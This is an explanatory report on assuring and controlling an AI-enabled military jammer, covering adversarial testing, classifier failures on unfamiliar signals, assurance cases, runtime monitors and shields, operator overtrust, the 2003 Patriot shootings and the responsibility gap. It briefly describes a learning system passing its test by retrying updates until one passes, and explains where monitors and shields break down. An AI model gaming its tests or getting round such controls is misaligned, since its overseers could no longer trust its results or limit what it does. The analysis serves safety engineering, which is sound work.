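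Opponents are a more serious problem, because they choose which signals to send. An opponent who studies the jammer can look for a signal that it misclassifies and send it repeatedly. A jammer that fails once in 10,000 ordinary signals might fail every time on this one, so its failure rate in the test would be a poor predictor of how often it fails against that opponent.

Testers therefore need a team that plays the opponent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, requires tests against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker designs inputs to fool it. It also requires tests of whether an attacker can learn about the model by querying it. The team's results are better expressed as the effort needed to make the system fail than as a failure rate. The team might report that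 four engineers who knew the design took nine days to find a signal that made the jammer transmit on the airport's frequency. The finding would go out of date as opponents got better tools.

### How classifiers perform on unfamiliar signals

The best recent measurement comes from Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, with funding from the French defence ministry. They trained a neural network on synthetic data to recognise 24 types of modulation, the way a radio wave is varied to carry information. On new synthetic signals it was right 61.4% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the signals were strong. They then tested it on nearly three million samples of the same 24 types, sent by real radios across a shielded room. Accuracy fell to 23.2%, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

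Stronger signals did not clearly help in the shielded room, so noise alone cannot explain the fall. Real radios have imperfect oscillators and amplifiers, and their signals reflect off walls. A shielded room is also an easy test, since it keeps out other people's transmissions. When Joly and colleagues took the network first trained on synthetic signals and retrained it on a small share of the real recordings, it did better than a network trained from scratch. Synthetic signals therefore seem useful for training but misleading as a final test. *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC* (2026), a study of signal classification for electronic warfare, gives the same warning and adds that a badly pointed antenna degrades directional links further.

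That experiment used familiar types of signal in unfamiliar conditions. A new type of signal is harder to handle, because an ordinary classifier can only choose among the labels it already has. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) argues that assuming every type is known in advance is too strict, because there are so many types and an intruder may send one of its own.

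Engineers can add an "unknown" label, but this can make a classifier less accurate on known signals. The survey *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025) describes a classifier that was 94.5% accurate on known signals but could not detect unknown ones. A version with that ability detected 95.5% of unknown signals, but its accuracy on known signals fell to 86%. Both figures exclude signals weaker than the noise. If the example jammer encountered ten new signals a week and performed equally well, it would still mistake a new signal for a familiar one about every two weeks.

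*Seeing Radio* (2026) withheld 16 types of modulation from training, and the best model's accuracy fell from 89.55% to 78.90%. This was a mild test, because the names of the withheld types were still among the possible answers.

None of these classifiers is a military product, and better ones may exist in secret. But these classifiers lose many percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar signals, while the example jammer is supposed to err on only one signal in 10,000.

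### What current guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in input can change the output unpredictably. It advises testers to join a project early, test more densely than usual, and add mathematical proofs where they can. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives similar guidance for systems that work with few or no human operators.

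The manual on operational testing is stricter and requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. It mentions cognitive electronic attack by name but excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. The manual would cover the example jammer's classifier if engineers trained it on labelled signals, but not a jammer that learned its techniques by trial and error.

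In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires tests across all the conditions an AI system is meant for, including at their limits, and proof that it behaves safely outside them. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The directive accepts that some applications cannot be assured well enough and says forces must not adopt AI for them. A later Ministry of Defence report describes the directive as the principal policy framework.

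Political pressure in Washington favours speed. In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) groups testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The memorandum creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their release. That deadline is aimed at general-purpose models rather than products like a jammer's classifier, but a programme office facing a 150-day test could still ask the board to waive the manual's procedures. The procedures may change anyway, because the department told GAO that it planned to revise its policies on weapon testing by the end of 2026.

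### An assurance case for the jammer

No single test can show that a system is safe, so engineers combine the results in an assurance case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

One claim about the supervised jammer might be that fewer than one in 10,000 of its classifications at this base will lead it to jam a protected signal. The argument has three steps. The first is that the jammer met this limit in a test, supported by the record of 30,000 trials. The second is that the test signals resembled those at the base, supported by a survey of radio traffic around it. The third is that the jammer at the base runs the model that engineers tested, supported by a digital fingerprint showing that the two copies are identical.

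Laying out the argument this way makes it easy to challenge. If the airport installs a new radar after the survey, the second step fails, even though the test record hasn't changed. A reviewer would also notice that no step deals with deceptive signals. The engineers would then have to add the results from the team that played the opponent, or restrict the claim to ordinary traffic.

The people who write an assurance case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, which weakens the method. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. An assurance case for a jammer therefore needs reviewers whose job is to look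 for the step in the argument that fails.

### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which engineers repeat as problems appear. For the example jammer they would go roughly as follows:

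1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide how much of the jammer's safety depends on the classifier. They can ask less of it if an independent lock-out filter also protects the airport, but they must allow for operators who trust the machine too readily.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as misclassifying fewer than 1 in 10,000 airport signals down to a stated signal strength.
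3. **Data management.** They collect separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model, test it and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers check every requirement on data the developers have never seen. They may also prove mathematically that small changes to a signal leave its label the same, which helps only if "small" corresponds to something real, such as a known amount of noise.
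6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole jammer in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through a complete case for a car component that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes, and reports that the method yields 34 items of evidence in all. This shows that a team can finish the process. Jamming is a harder problem, though, because an opponent can redesign its equipment to defeat the system.

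AMLAS relies on the wider safety process, such as the scoring under MIL-STD-882E, to determine how much risk is acceptable. It deals mainly with models that learn before deployment. Engineers must repeat the sixth stage for every update, which is reasonable if updates come twice a year but very demanding if they come every night.

### Readiness levels for military AI

Programme managers often want a simpler answer than an assurance case, namely whether a technology is ready. The Pentagon's usual scale, the Technology Readiness Level, runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their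 alternative keeps the idea of stages and adds five criteria, all of which a system must meet:

| Criterion | What it would mean for the example jammer |
|---|---|
| Alignment | It keeps to its orders and the rules of engagement, even in unusual situations |
| Justified confidence | Test results support the claimed error rate, including in bad conditions |
| Governance | Named people monitor the model and can withdraw it |
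| Data readiness | The training and test signals resemble those at the base |
| Human readiness | Operators know when the jammer tends to be wrong |

The main benefit is that a high score on one criterion cannot hide a low score on another. A jammer with excellent test results would not be ready if all its test signals came from a desert range. Browne and Bailey would allow an urgently needed system to be deployed with a documented shortfall, but would normally treat a low score on alignment or confidence as a reason to stop.

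The criteria are largely qualitative, and the paper leaves whoever applies them to set most of the pass marks. It concedes that complete confidence is impossible and that governance can turn into box-ticking. None of the five criteria directly covers how a neighbouring state would interpret the use of a jammer near a tense border.

### Which evidence lapses when the model changes

Certification applies to specified conditions at a particular time, as Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out, so it means less as a weapon keeps learning. How much less depends on the type of evidence:

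| Evidence | After the field-learning jammer changes its model |
|---|---|
| Tests of switches, amplifiers and antennas | Still valid |
| Tests of the lock-out filter | Valid if the filter works independently of the model |
| Survey of radio traffic | Valid until the surroundings change |
| Error rate of the classifier | Lapses |
| Results from the team that played the opponent | Lapse, since old tricks may fail and new ones may work |
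| Weapons review | Valid while the model stays within the limits the lawyers reviewed |

Field experience cannot replace the lapsed error rate. If the jammer updates its model every night, each model classifies about 200 signals before the next update. A day without errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which is 150 times the limit. Some errors would also go unnoticed, because nobody at the base knows the true source of every signal.

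Testing with recordings is quicker, since a computer can replay 30,000 signals in far less than 150 days. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a network that learns new signals may stop recognising old ones (catastrophic forgetting).

Reusing the same recordings gradually weakens the test, though. If the jammer keeps trying updates until one passes, it is in effect training on the test. Even with fresh recordings each time, a model with an error rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if 40 such models were tested in a year, about two would pass. Testers therefore have to add new recordings regularly and store them where the learning software cannot use them.

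### When a change needs a new test or review

Official guidance on testing requires programmes to plan for retests but, like Directive 3000.09, does not specify how much change should trigger one. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must set criteria for new tests after fielding, and test plans must state when and how often a model trains. Testers must also support ways of reverting to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. The guidebook for AI-enabled systems tells programmes to consider recertification under Directive 3000.09. JSP 936 requires procedures to keep any modified AI assured, and advises planners to decide in advance how to control a system that learns in use.

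A programme therefore has to write its own triggers. For the example jammer, reasonable ones would be:

- After any change to the model, engineers or automatic software replay the recordings of protected signals before the new model can control the transmitter.
- If an error rate rises above the figure in the assurance case, independent testers examine the new model in full before it goes back into use.
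- If the jammer is to target a new kind of signal, use a new jamming technique or move to a new site, the programme asks its lawyers and senior officials whether their approvals still hold.

### Freezing, batching or bounding the learning

The simplest option is to freeze the model, which turns the field-learning version into the supervised one. The evidence stays valid for as long as the surroundings stay the same, and testing costs the least. But drones change, and when one arrives with an unfamiliar radio, the base may have no protection against it until engineers release an update. A frozen model also still needs monitoring, because changes in the environment can make a fielded system's performance drift from its test results, as the Department of Defense guidebook warns.

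Approving updates in batches keeps some of the benefit of learning. The jammer records signals, and engineers retrain the model, test it and decide whether to release it. Before release, the new model can run in shadow mode, classifying live signals while the old model controls the transmitter. Classifying 30,000 signals this way at one base would take 150 days, which allows about two updates a year. Ten bases could pool their results and finish in 15 days, but only if their radio traffic were similar, and few bases are near both an airport and a rival's border. The test team and its equipment also have to stay in place permanently after the jammer is fielded.

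The third option is to let the jammer learn within tested bounds. Engineers might allow the model to relearn how to tell drones apart, while a fixed component that the model cannot alter controls which frequencies the jammer may use. The claim that the jammer never transmits on the airport's frequency would depend on the fixed component, so updates to the model would not invalidate it. Engineers would still have to show that the component keeps enforcing the frequency limits during operation.

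Bounds also have drawbacks. The jammer could not follow a drone that moved to a forbidden frequency. The evidence would cover only the harms that somebody had set a bound for, which might leave out harm to the neighbour's warning radar. The evidence also would not show that the jammer still stops drones, because an opponent could send misleading signals until the model learned to ignore a real one.

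For a base this close to a nuclear-armed rival, updating in batches is probably the best default. This is slow, which conflicts with the Department of War's aim of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", and in wartime a commander may have good reason to want a new model within days. One compromise would be to release an urgent update after replaying the recordings, and to have an operator approve each transmission until the shadow trial is complete. Learning at the base is easier to defend for narrow choices, such as which jamming technique to use against a drone the jammer has already identified, on frequencies that engineers have cleared.

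## Limiting and supervising the system in use

Testing cannot rule out errors, so the people who field the example jammer have to limit the harm a mistake can do. They can set fixed limits on the transmitter that apply whatever the classifier concludes, and they can have a person supervise the jammer. Fixed limits are more dependable, but they only guard against harms that somebody foresaw. A supervisor may notice other harms too, if they have enough time and are willing to doubt what the screen shows.

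### Limits on power, area, time and frequency

Limiting a jammer's power also limits the area it can affect. Because received power falls with the square of distance, cutting the transmitter to a sixteenth of its power cuts its reach to a quarter. If the example jammer could disrupt a drone as far away as the border, 20 km, at full power, it could disrupt the same drone only up to 5 km away at a sixteenth of that power. The neighbour might still detect the jamming, since a good surveillance receiver picks up signals far too weak to disrupt anything. Terrain and an aircraft's height also change the reach, so engineers would have to measure the signal at the border and along the approach path.

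Time limits work best when the jammer is silent by default. If the transmitter needs a fresh permission from the operator's console every two seconds and switches itself off without one, jamming ends within two seconds of the link breaking. A jammer that transmits until it receives a stop command would keep jamming after the link broke. The cut-off needs its own power switch, because a timer that relied on the transmit switch could not stop the jamming if that switch stuck in the "on" position.

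Frequency limits are the strongest of these because they don't depend on identifying the received signal correctly. They depend only on the frequency the jammer is about to use, which is known before it transmits. If engineers bar the airport's navigation frequencies, the jammer can't transmit on them even when its classifier mistakes the airport's signal for a drone link. A filter that instead checks whether the received signal belongs to the airport can fail on the same measurements that caused the classifier's error.

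A ban on jamming certain frequencies gives drones a safe frequency to move to, and it doesn't protect civilians who share the drones' other frequencies. Many small drones, for example, use the same bands as Wi-Fi. Transmitters also emit signals outside their intended frequency. One working at 500 MHz emits a weaker copy of its signal at 1,000 MHz, in a band that aircraft use to measure their distance from ground beacons. Engineers therefore need a physical filter at the antenna as well as a rule in the software.

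### The restricted frequency list

US forces write such bans into a joint restricted frequency list, which has three classes:

- **Taboo** frequencies are friendly ones so important that friendly forces must never deliberately jam them. Distress and air-safety channels are typical.
- **Protected** frequencies are friendly ones in use for a particular operation. Forces avoid jamming them unless it is absolutely necessary or they have first coordinated with the unit concerned.
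- **Guarded** frequencies are enemy ones that friendly intelligence staff are listening to. A commander may order jamming after weighing the gain against the lost information.

"Protected" has a narrower meaning here than in the general term "protected signal". The airport's navigation signal would go on the list as "taboo", and so should the radio channel that people use to order jammers to stop.

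Only the taboo class easily suits a permanent block. Protected entries change with the operation, and exceptions depend on talking with another unit. Guarded entries require a judgment about intelligence that the jammer cannot make. It would be sensible for the example jammer to refuse to jam any of the three classes by default, and for people to lift the block on a protected or guarded entry for a fixed period.

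The list was designed to protect friendly communications and useful intelligence, not to prevent escalation. A neighbour's early-warning radar is not a friendly signal, so it would be guarded only if someone were collecting intelligence from it. Planners worried about the radar would have to add it specifically, and they could list only the frequencies they know about. Barring jamming across a whole band would also protect any wartime mode the neighbour has kept hidden there, but it might put frequencies that drones use off limits to jammers. Every entry restricts what jammers can do, so US doctrine calls for keeping the list as short as possible.

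An outdated list, like the file in the fault tree, is dangerous in a different way. The jammer could refuse to transmit if its copy is more than a day old, but a base that lost contact with headquarters during an attack would then lose its jammer too. A safer compromise is to let the protected and guarded entries expire but keep the taboo ones in force until someone replaces them.

### Runtime assurance and shielding

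Engineers can enforce rules like these with runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately verified component sits between the learned software and the hardware. A monitor checks each action the software proposes against written rules, and a simple backup takes over if the action breaks one. In the US Air Force flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the backup would have to keep an aircraft flying. A jammer's backup only has to stop transmitting, which is much easier to build, though stopping can be dangerous when drones are approaching.

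A small monitor is useful because engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network. If it decides on frequency and power alone, and there are 5,970 channels 1 MHz wide between 30 and 6,000 MHz and ten power settings, a computer can test all 59,700 combinations. Nobody could test every input to the classifier, because the possible inputs are practically endless. The monitor must also be the only route to the amplifier and hold its own copy of the frequency list, or it may fail together with the software it checks.

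*Shielding* applies this idea to reinforcement learning. A jammer that learns by trial and error might make a forbidden transmission while testing which actions earn a reward. A shield either removes unsafe actions from the software's options or replaces an unsafe choice after the software has made it. It can do this both in training and in use.

A shield has to look ahead, because an action can be safe now and still make a violation unavoidable. Suppose the jammer's antenna turns at 90 degrees a second and the transmitter takes 0.2 seconds to shut down. The beam moves 18 degrees in that time, so a monitor that waited until the beam reached the border would act too late. To avoid this, engineers describe mathematically how the system can change from one moment to the next. A computer then searches for a set of states W with this property:

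for every state in W, at least one action leads only to states that are also in W, whatever the surroundings do.

The shield permits only those actions, so a jammer that starts in W stays in W at every step. If every state in W satisfies the rule, the jammer never breaks the rule, however badly the learned software behaves.

This strong guarantee depends on three assumptions: the mathematical description includes everything the real equipment can do, the sensors report the current state correctly, and the shield runs in time on hardware that carries out its commands. If the transmitter takes 0.3 seconds to shut down on a hot day, the beam moves 27 degrees in that time and the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only the written rule, so a jammer that never transmitted would satisfy it while failing to stop drones from flying over the base.

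The assumption about sensors is the weak point for electronic warfare. The shield can enforce a rule such as "Never jam a warning radar" only if a classifier correctly identifies which signals come from radars. If the classifier labels the neighbour's radar as a drone link, the shield allows the jamming, even though the proof remains formally correct. "Never transmit between these two frequencies" concerns only the jammer's own output, so the shield can enforce it even when the classifier is wrong. Engineers should write rules about the jammer's output wherever they can, and treat rules that depend on recognising signals as an extra layer.

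### How much a supervisor can prevent

If the operator realises at once that something is wrong, the supervised jammer can act 50 times before it stops (5 seconds ÷ 0.1 seconds). If the operator takes another 30 seconds to realise, it can act 350 times. Training the operator to stop it in 2 seconds would still allow 20 actions, even if the operator noticed the problem immediately.

It is more effective to slow the software at the right moment, for example by having it act once against a newly detected signal and then wait 6 seconds before acting again. An operator who noticed a mistake immediately could stop the jammer after a single action. During the wait, an approaching drone flying at 20 metres a second would come 120 metres closer, which matters little if it is 2 km away but a great deal if it is 200 metres away.

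An armed force can place the human decision at different points:

| Arrangement | When a person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every transmission | Too slow when many drones arrive together |
| Supervision with a veto | After the jamming has begun | The harm may come before the veto |
| Approval of a bounded mission | Before the jammer is armed | Conditions may change after the approval |

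Requiring an operator to approve each action gives the most control when there are few actions to approve. But if 20 drones arrive together and the operator takes 5 seconds over each, the last decision comes after 100 seconds, by which time a drone travelling at 20 metres per second has flown 2 km. Operators under this pressure will probably start approving actions faster than they can judge them.

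A veto can stop harm that builds up or recurs, but not harm done by the first transmission. (Whether anyone can fairly blame a supervisor who had no time to act is a separate problem.)

In a bounded mission, the commander decides in advance what the system may do. An order might allow it to jam drone control links in the sector facing away from the border, on listed frequencies and below a set power, until six in the morning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision-support software. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) explain that narrow limits help because the clearer a tool's scope, the easier it is to make sure that it works within that scope, and the less likely people are to use it in ways nobody tested. Their example is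 a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, which may not work on pictures of Germany.

An air ambulance may enter the sector an hour after a commander approves a type of target in advance. The approval should therefore lapse when listed conditions change, and an operator should still watch the jammer and be able to veto its actions. Under Directive 3000.09, this kind of approval makes the jammer an autonomous weapon system, so its paperwork must treat it as one.

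### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving has no good reason to doubt the machine. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and official inquiries examined both cases.

On 22 March an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen.

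The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory factors. Engineers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and the resulting criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of what else was in the air.

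The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules. Human control therefore added almost nothing to the computer's classification, even though the crew made the decision and followed the rules.

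In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Adding reviewers helps little if their information is misleading in the same way.

The Patriot's error rate looks tiny as a share of coalition flights but alarming as a share of the targets it fired on. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reports that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that US batteries fired on only 11 targets during the campaign, and two of those (18%) were friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate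 classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports an enemy.

The same would be true of the example jammer at a quiet border. If one real drone appeared every ten days, the jammer would classify about 2,000 other signals in between. If it mistook one in 1,000 of those for a drone, about two of every three drone alerts would be false. An operator told that the classifier was 99.9% accurate would be badly misled about what an alert meant.

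The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. But its largely automatic operation was designed for a heavy missile attack, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. For a jammer, this suggests that the amount of human control should vary with conditions. The operator can approve each transmission on a quiet day, when most alerts may be false and there is time to check them, and switch to a bounded mission when a real attack leaves no time for approvals.

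Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the failures to problems that began long before the first shooting. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but later software didn't fully correct the problem and crew training never covered it. As engineers automated more functions over 25 years, the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but training still consisted largely of drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, because they largely did what the Army had taught them.

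Operators can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training should therefore teach operators which signals the jammer tends to get wrong, rather than simply teaching them to distrust it.

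### Experiments on trusting automated advice

We can learn how often people defer to a machine from experiments, at least for simple tasks, but not from the Patriot cases, because inquiries examine only the disasters.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone-strike task. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

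| | In a laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes. Making it less human made little difference, as online participants deferred in 65.1% of disagreements even when it gave its answers only in a text box. People who felt less sure of their first answer were more likely to defer. But participants were not soldiers, never learned whether they had been right, and were doing a task unlike real targeting. The results show how readily people defer when they are unsure and have no way to check, and an operator looking at an unfamiliar signal may face both conditions.

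Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

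The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while the public's rates barely differed. In the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, the public followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time. None of these rates can be compared directly with those in the robot study, which counted reversals only where the robot disagreed.

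Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, though they accept that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, which is close to chance. Another possible factor is that the public took the survey three years earlier. If skill is the explanation, operators who can identify signals themselves are better placed to resist a wrong label.

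A more accurate system can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The example jammer makes a mistake about every five days. Three operators working eight-hour shifts would get very little practice at catching mistakes, because each would see one about every 15 days and would see a protected signal jammed only two or three times a year.

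The base could supply the practice by disconnecting the transmitter and showing operators recorded signals with false labels. Airport security staff already get similar practice from software that inserts pictures of weapons into their X-ray images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. This reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from air defence. The first method would be easy to try with the operator-approved jammer by having the operator name the signal before seeing the classifier's label, although there would be no time for this in a mass attack.

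### Monitoring in the 2026 targeting doctrine

The unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg News reviewed, foresees AI starting actions under human monitoring. It also goes beyond supervision, stating that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

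Approval can already be hurried. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News they hoped automation would also catch human mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. A jammer's software could likewise flag an operator's order to transmit near an airport frequency.

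The Pentagon stated that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The second statement describes present systems, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine. But the supervised jammer selects its own targets, so the Pentagon could not field it and keep making that statement unless it held that jamming a signal is not striking a target. An official used to missiles also might not regard a one-second jamming transmission as a critical decision, even when a neighbour's warning radar is in range.

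## Assigning responsibility for what the system does

Suppose the supervised version of the example jammer mistakes the airport's navigation signal for a drone's control link, and the lock-out filter fails to block the transmission. The operator takes 40 seconds to notice. By then an airliner has broken off its landing so sharply that a passenger has broken an arm. Engineers trained the classifier, an officer approved the site and the operator was on shift, but none of them wanted to jam the airport. Whether any of them is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

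### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Question to settle | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Did a person, company or state break the law, or do they owe compensation? | Courts and governments |
| Command | Did the commander run the unit properly? | Senior officers |
| Professional | Did engineers, testers and lawyers work to the standard of their profession? | Employers, customers and professional bodies |
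| Moral | Does anyone deserve blame? | Anyone who judges the case |

Questions about who was at fault, who should pay and who should lose a post often have different answers. The British inquiry into the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 found that the crew had followed the rules, but it also found many faults in the design and the training. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. A commander can also lose a post over an accident for which no court would convict anyone.

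Criminal law is the least likely to apply to the jammer, because war crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, and the harm here came from a mistake.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But the behaviour of a machine that learns in use depends on what it has learned since it left the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

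In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates. Blaming the programmers would be unfair, because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon can err, and they cannot foresee the choices of a truly autonomous system. The commander accepts some risk, as with artillery that may miss, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that none of the three could fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons is wrong.

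He had in mind weapons far more capable than a jammer. Of the example jammer's three versions, only the one that learns in the field comes close to what Matthias described.

One view is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy a system. A driver who sets off with worn brakes is responsible for a crash even if they couldn't have foreseen which car they would hit. Similarly, an officer who switches on a jammer that learns in the field near an airport knows it may make mistakes nobody has listed. This argument works well when the risk was unreasonable. If the risk was reasonable and harm happened anyway, the officer is still responsible for taking the risk, but less clearly to blame for the harm. Headquarters may also have made the real decision when it sent the jammer to the base.

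Another reply is that the state is responsible even if no individual is at fault. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it violates the law. Victims therefore don't have to find a guilty officer, but they do have to show that the state broke a rule, which is difficult if it took every feasible precaution. Payment by a state also doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the deaths.

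Designers share the duty because they decide what the jammer may learn, which signals it trains on and whether its mistakes leave a record. But each designer may have made only a small contribution, and on a large team it can be hard to say whose choice mattered.

These replies leave a much smaller gap, limited to harms that follow from reasonable decisions by everyone involved. Such harms also occur in civil engineering and medicine, where people often accept that nobody is to blame. People disagree about whether killing in war needs a stricter standard. Sparrow thought it did, and his argument is stronger against a weapon meant to kill than against a jammer that might cause deaths indirectly.

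### What a commander has to know

In law, "command responsibility" means a superior's liability for crimes committed by subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out the duties behind it. A superior is responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who "should have known".

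The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit a jammer well, because a jammer is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator has done nothing unlawful either, the commander cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime. The commander may still have broken the law directly, for example by ordering an attack without taking feasible precautions.

Even if lawyers extended the doctrine to machines, the knowledge requirement would still cause problems. A commander who knows that one classification in 10,000 is wrong knows that mistakes will happen, but not which signal will cause the next one. If reports then show that the jammer disrupts the airport whenever a particular beacon is on, the commander of the supervised version has a specific warning and must act on it, because that version will keep making the same mistake. The field-learning version may have stopped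 making last week's mistake and started making a different one.

If commanders were liable only for what they actually knew, they would have an incentive not to read the reports. A "should have known" standard reduces that incentive, but someone still has to decide what a reasonable commander would have found out.

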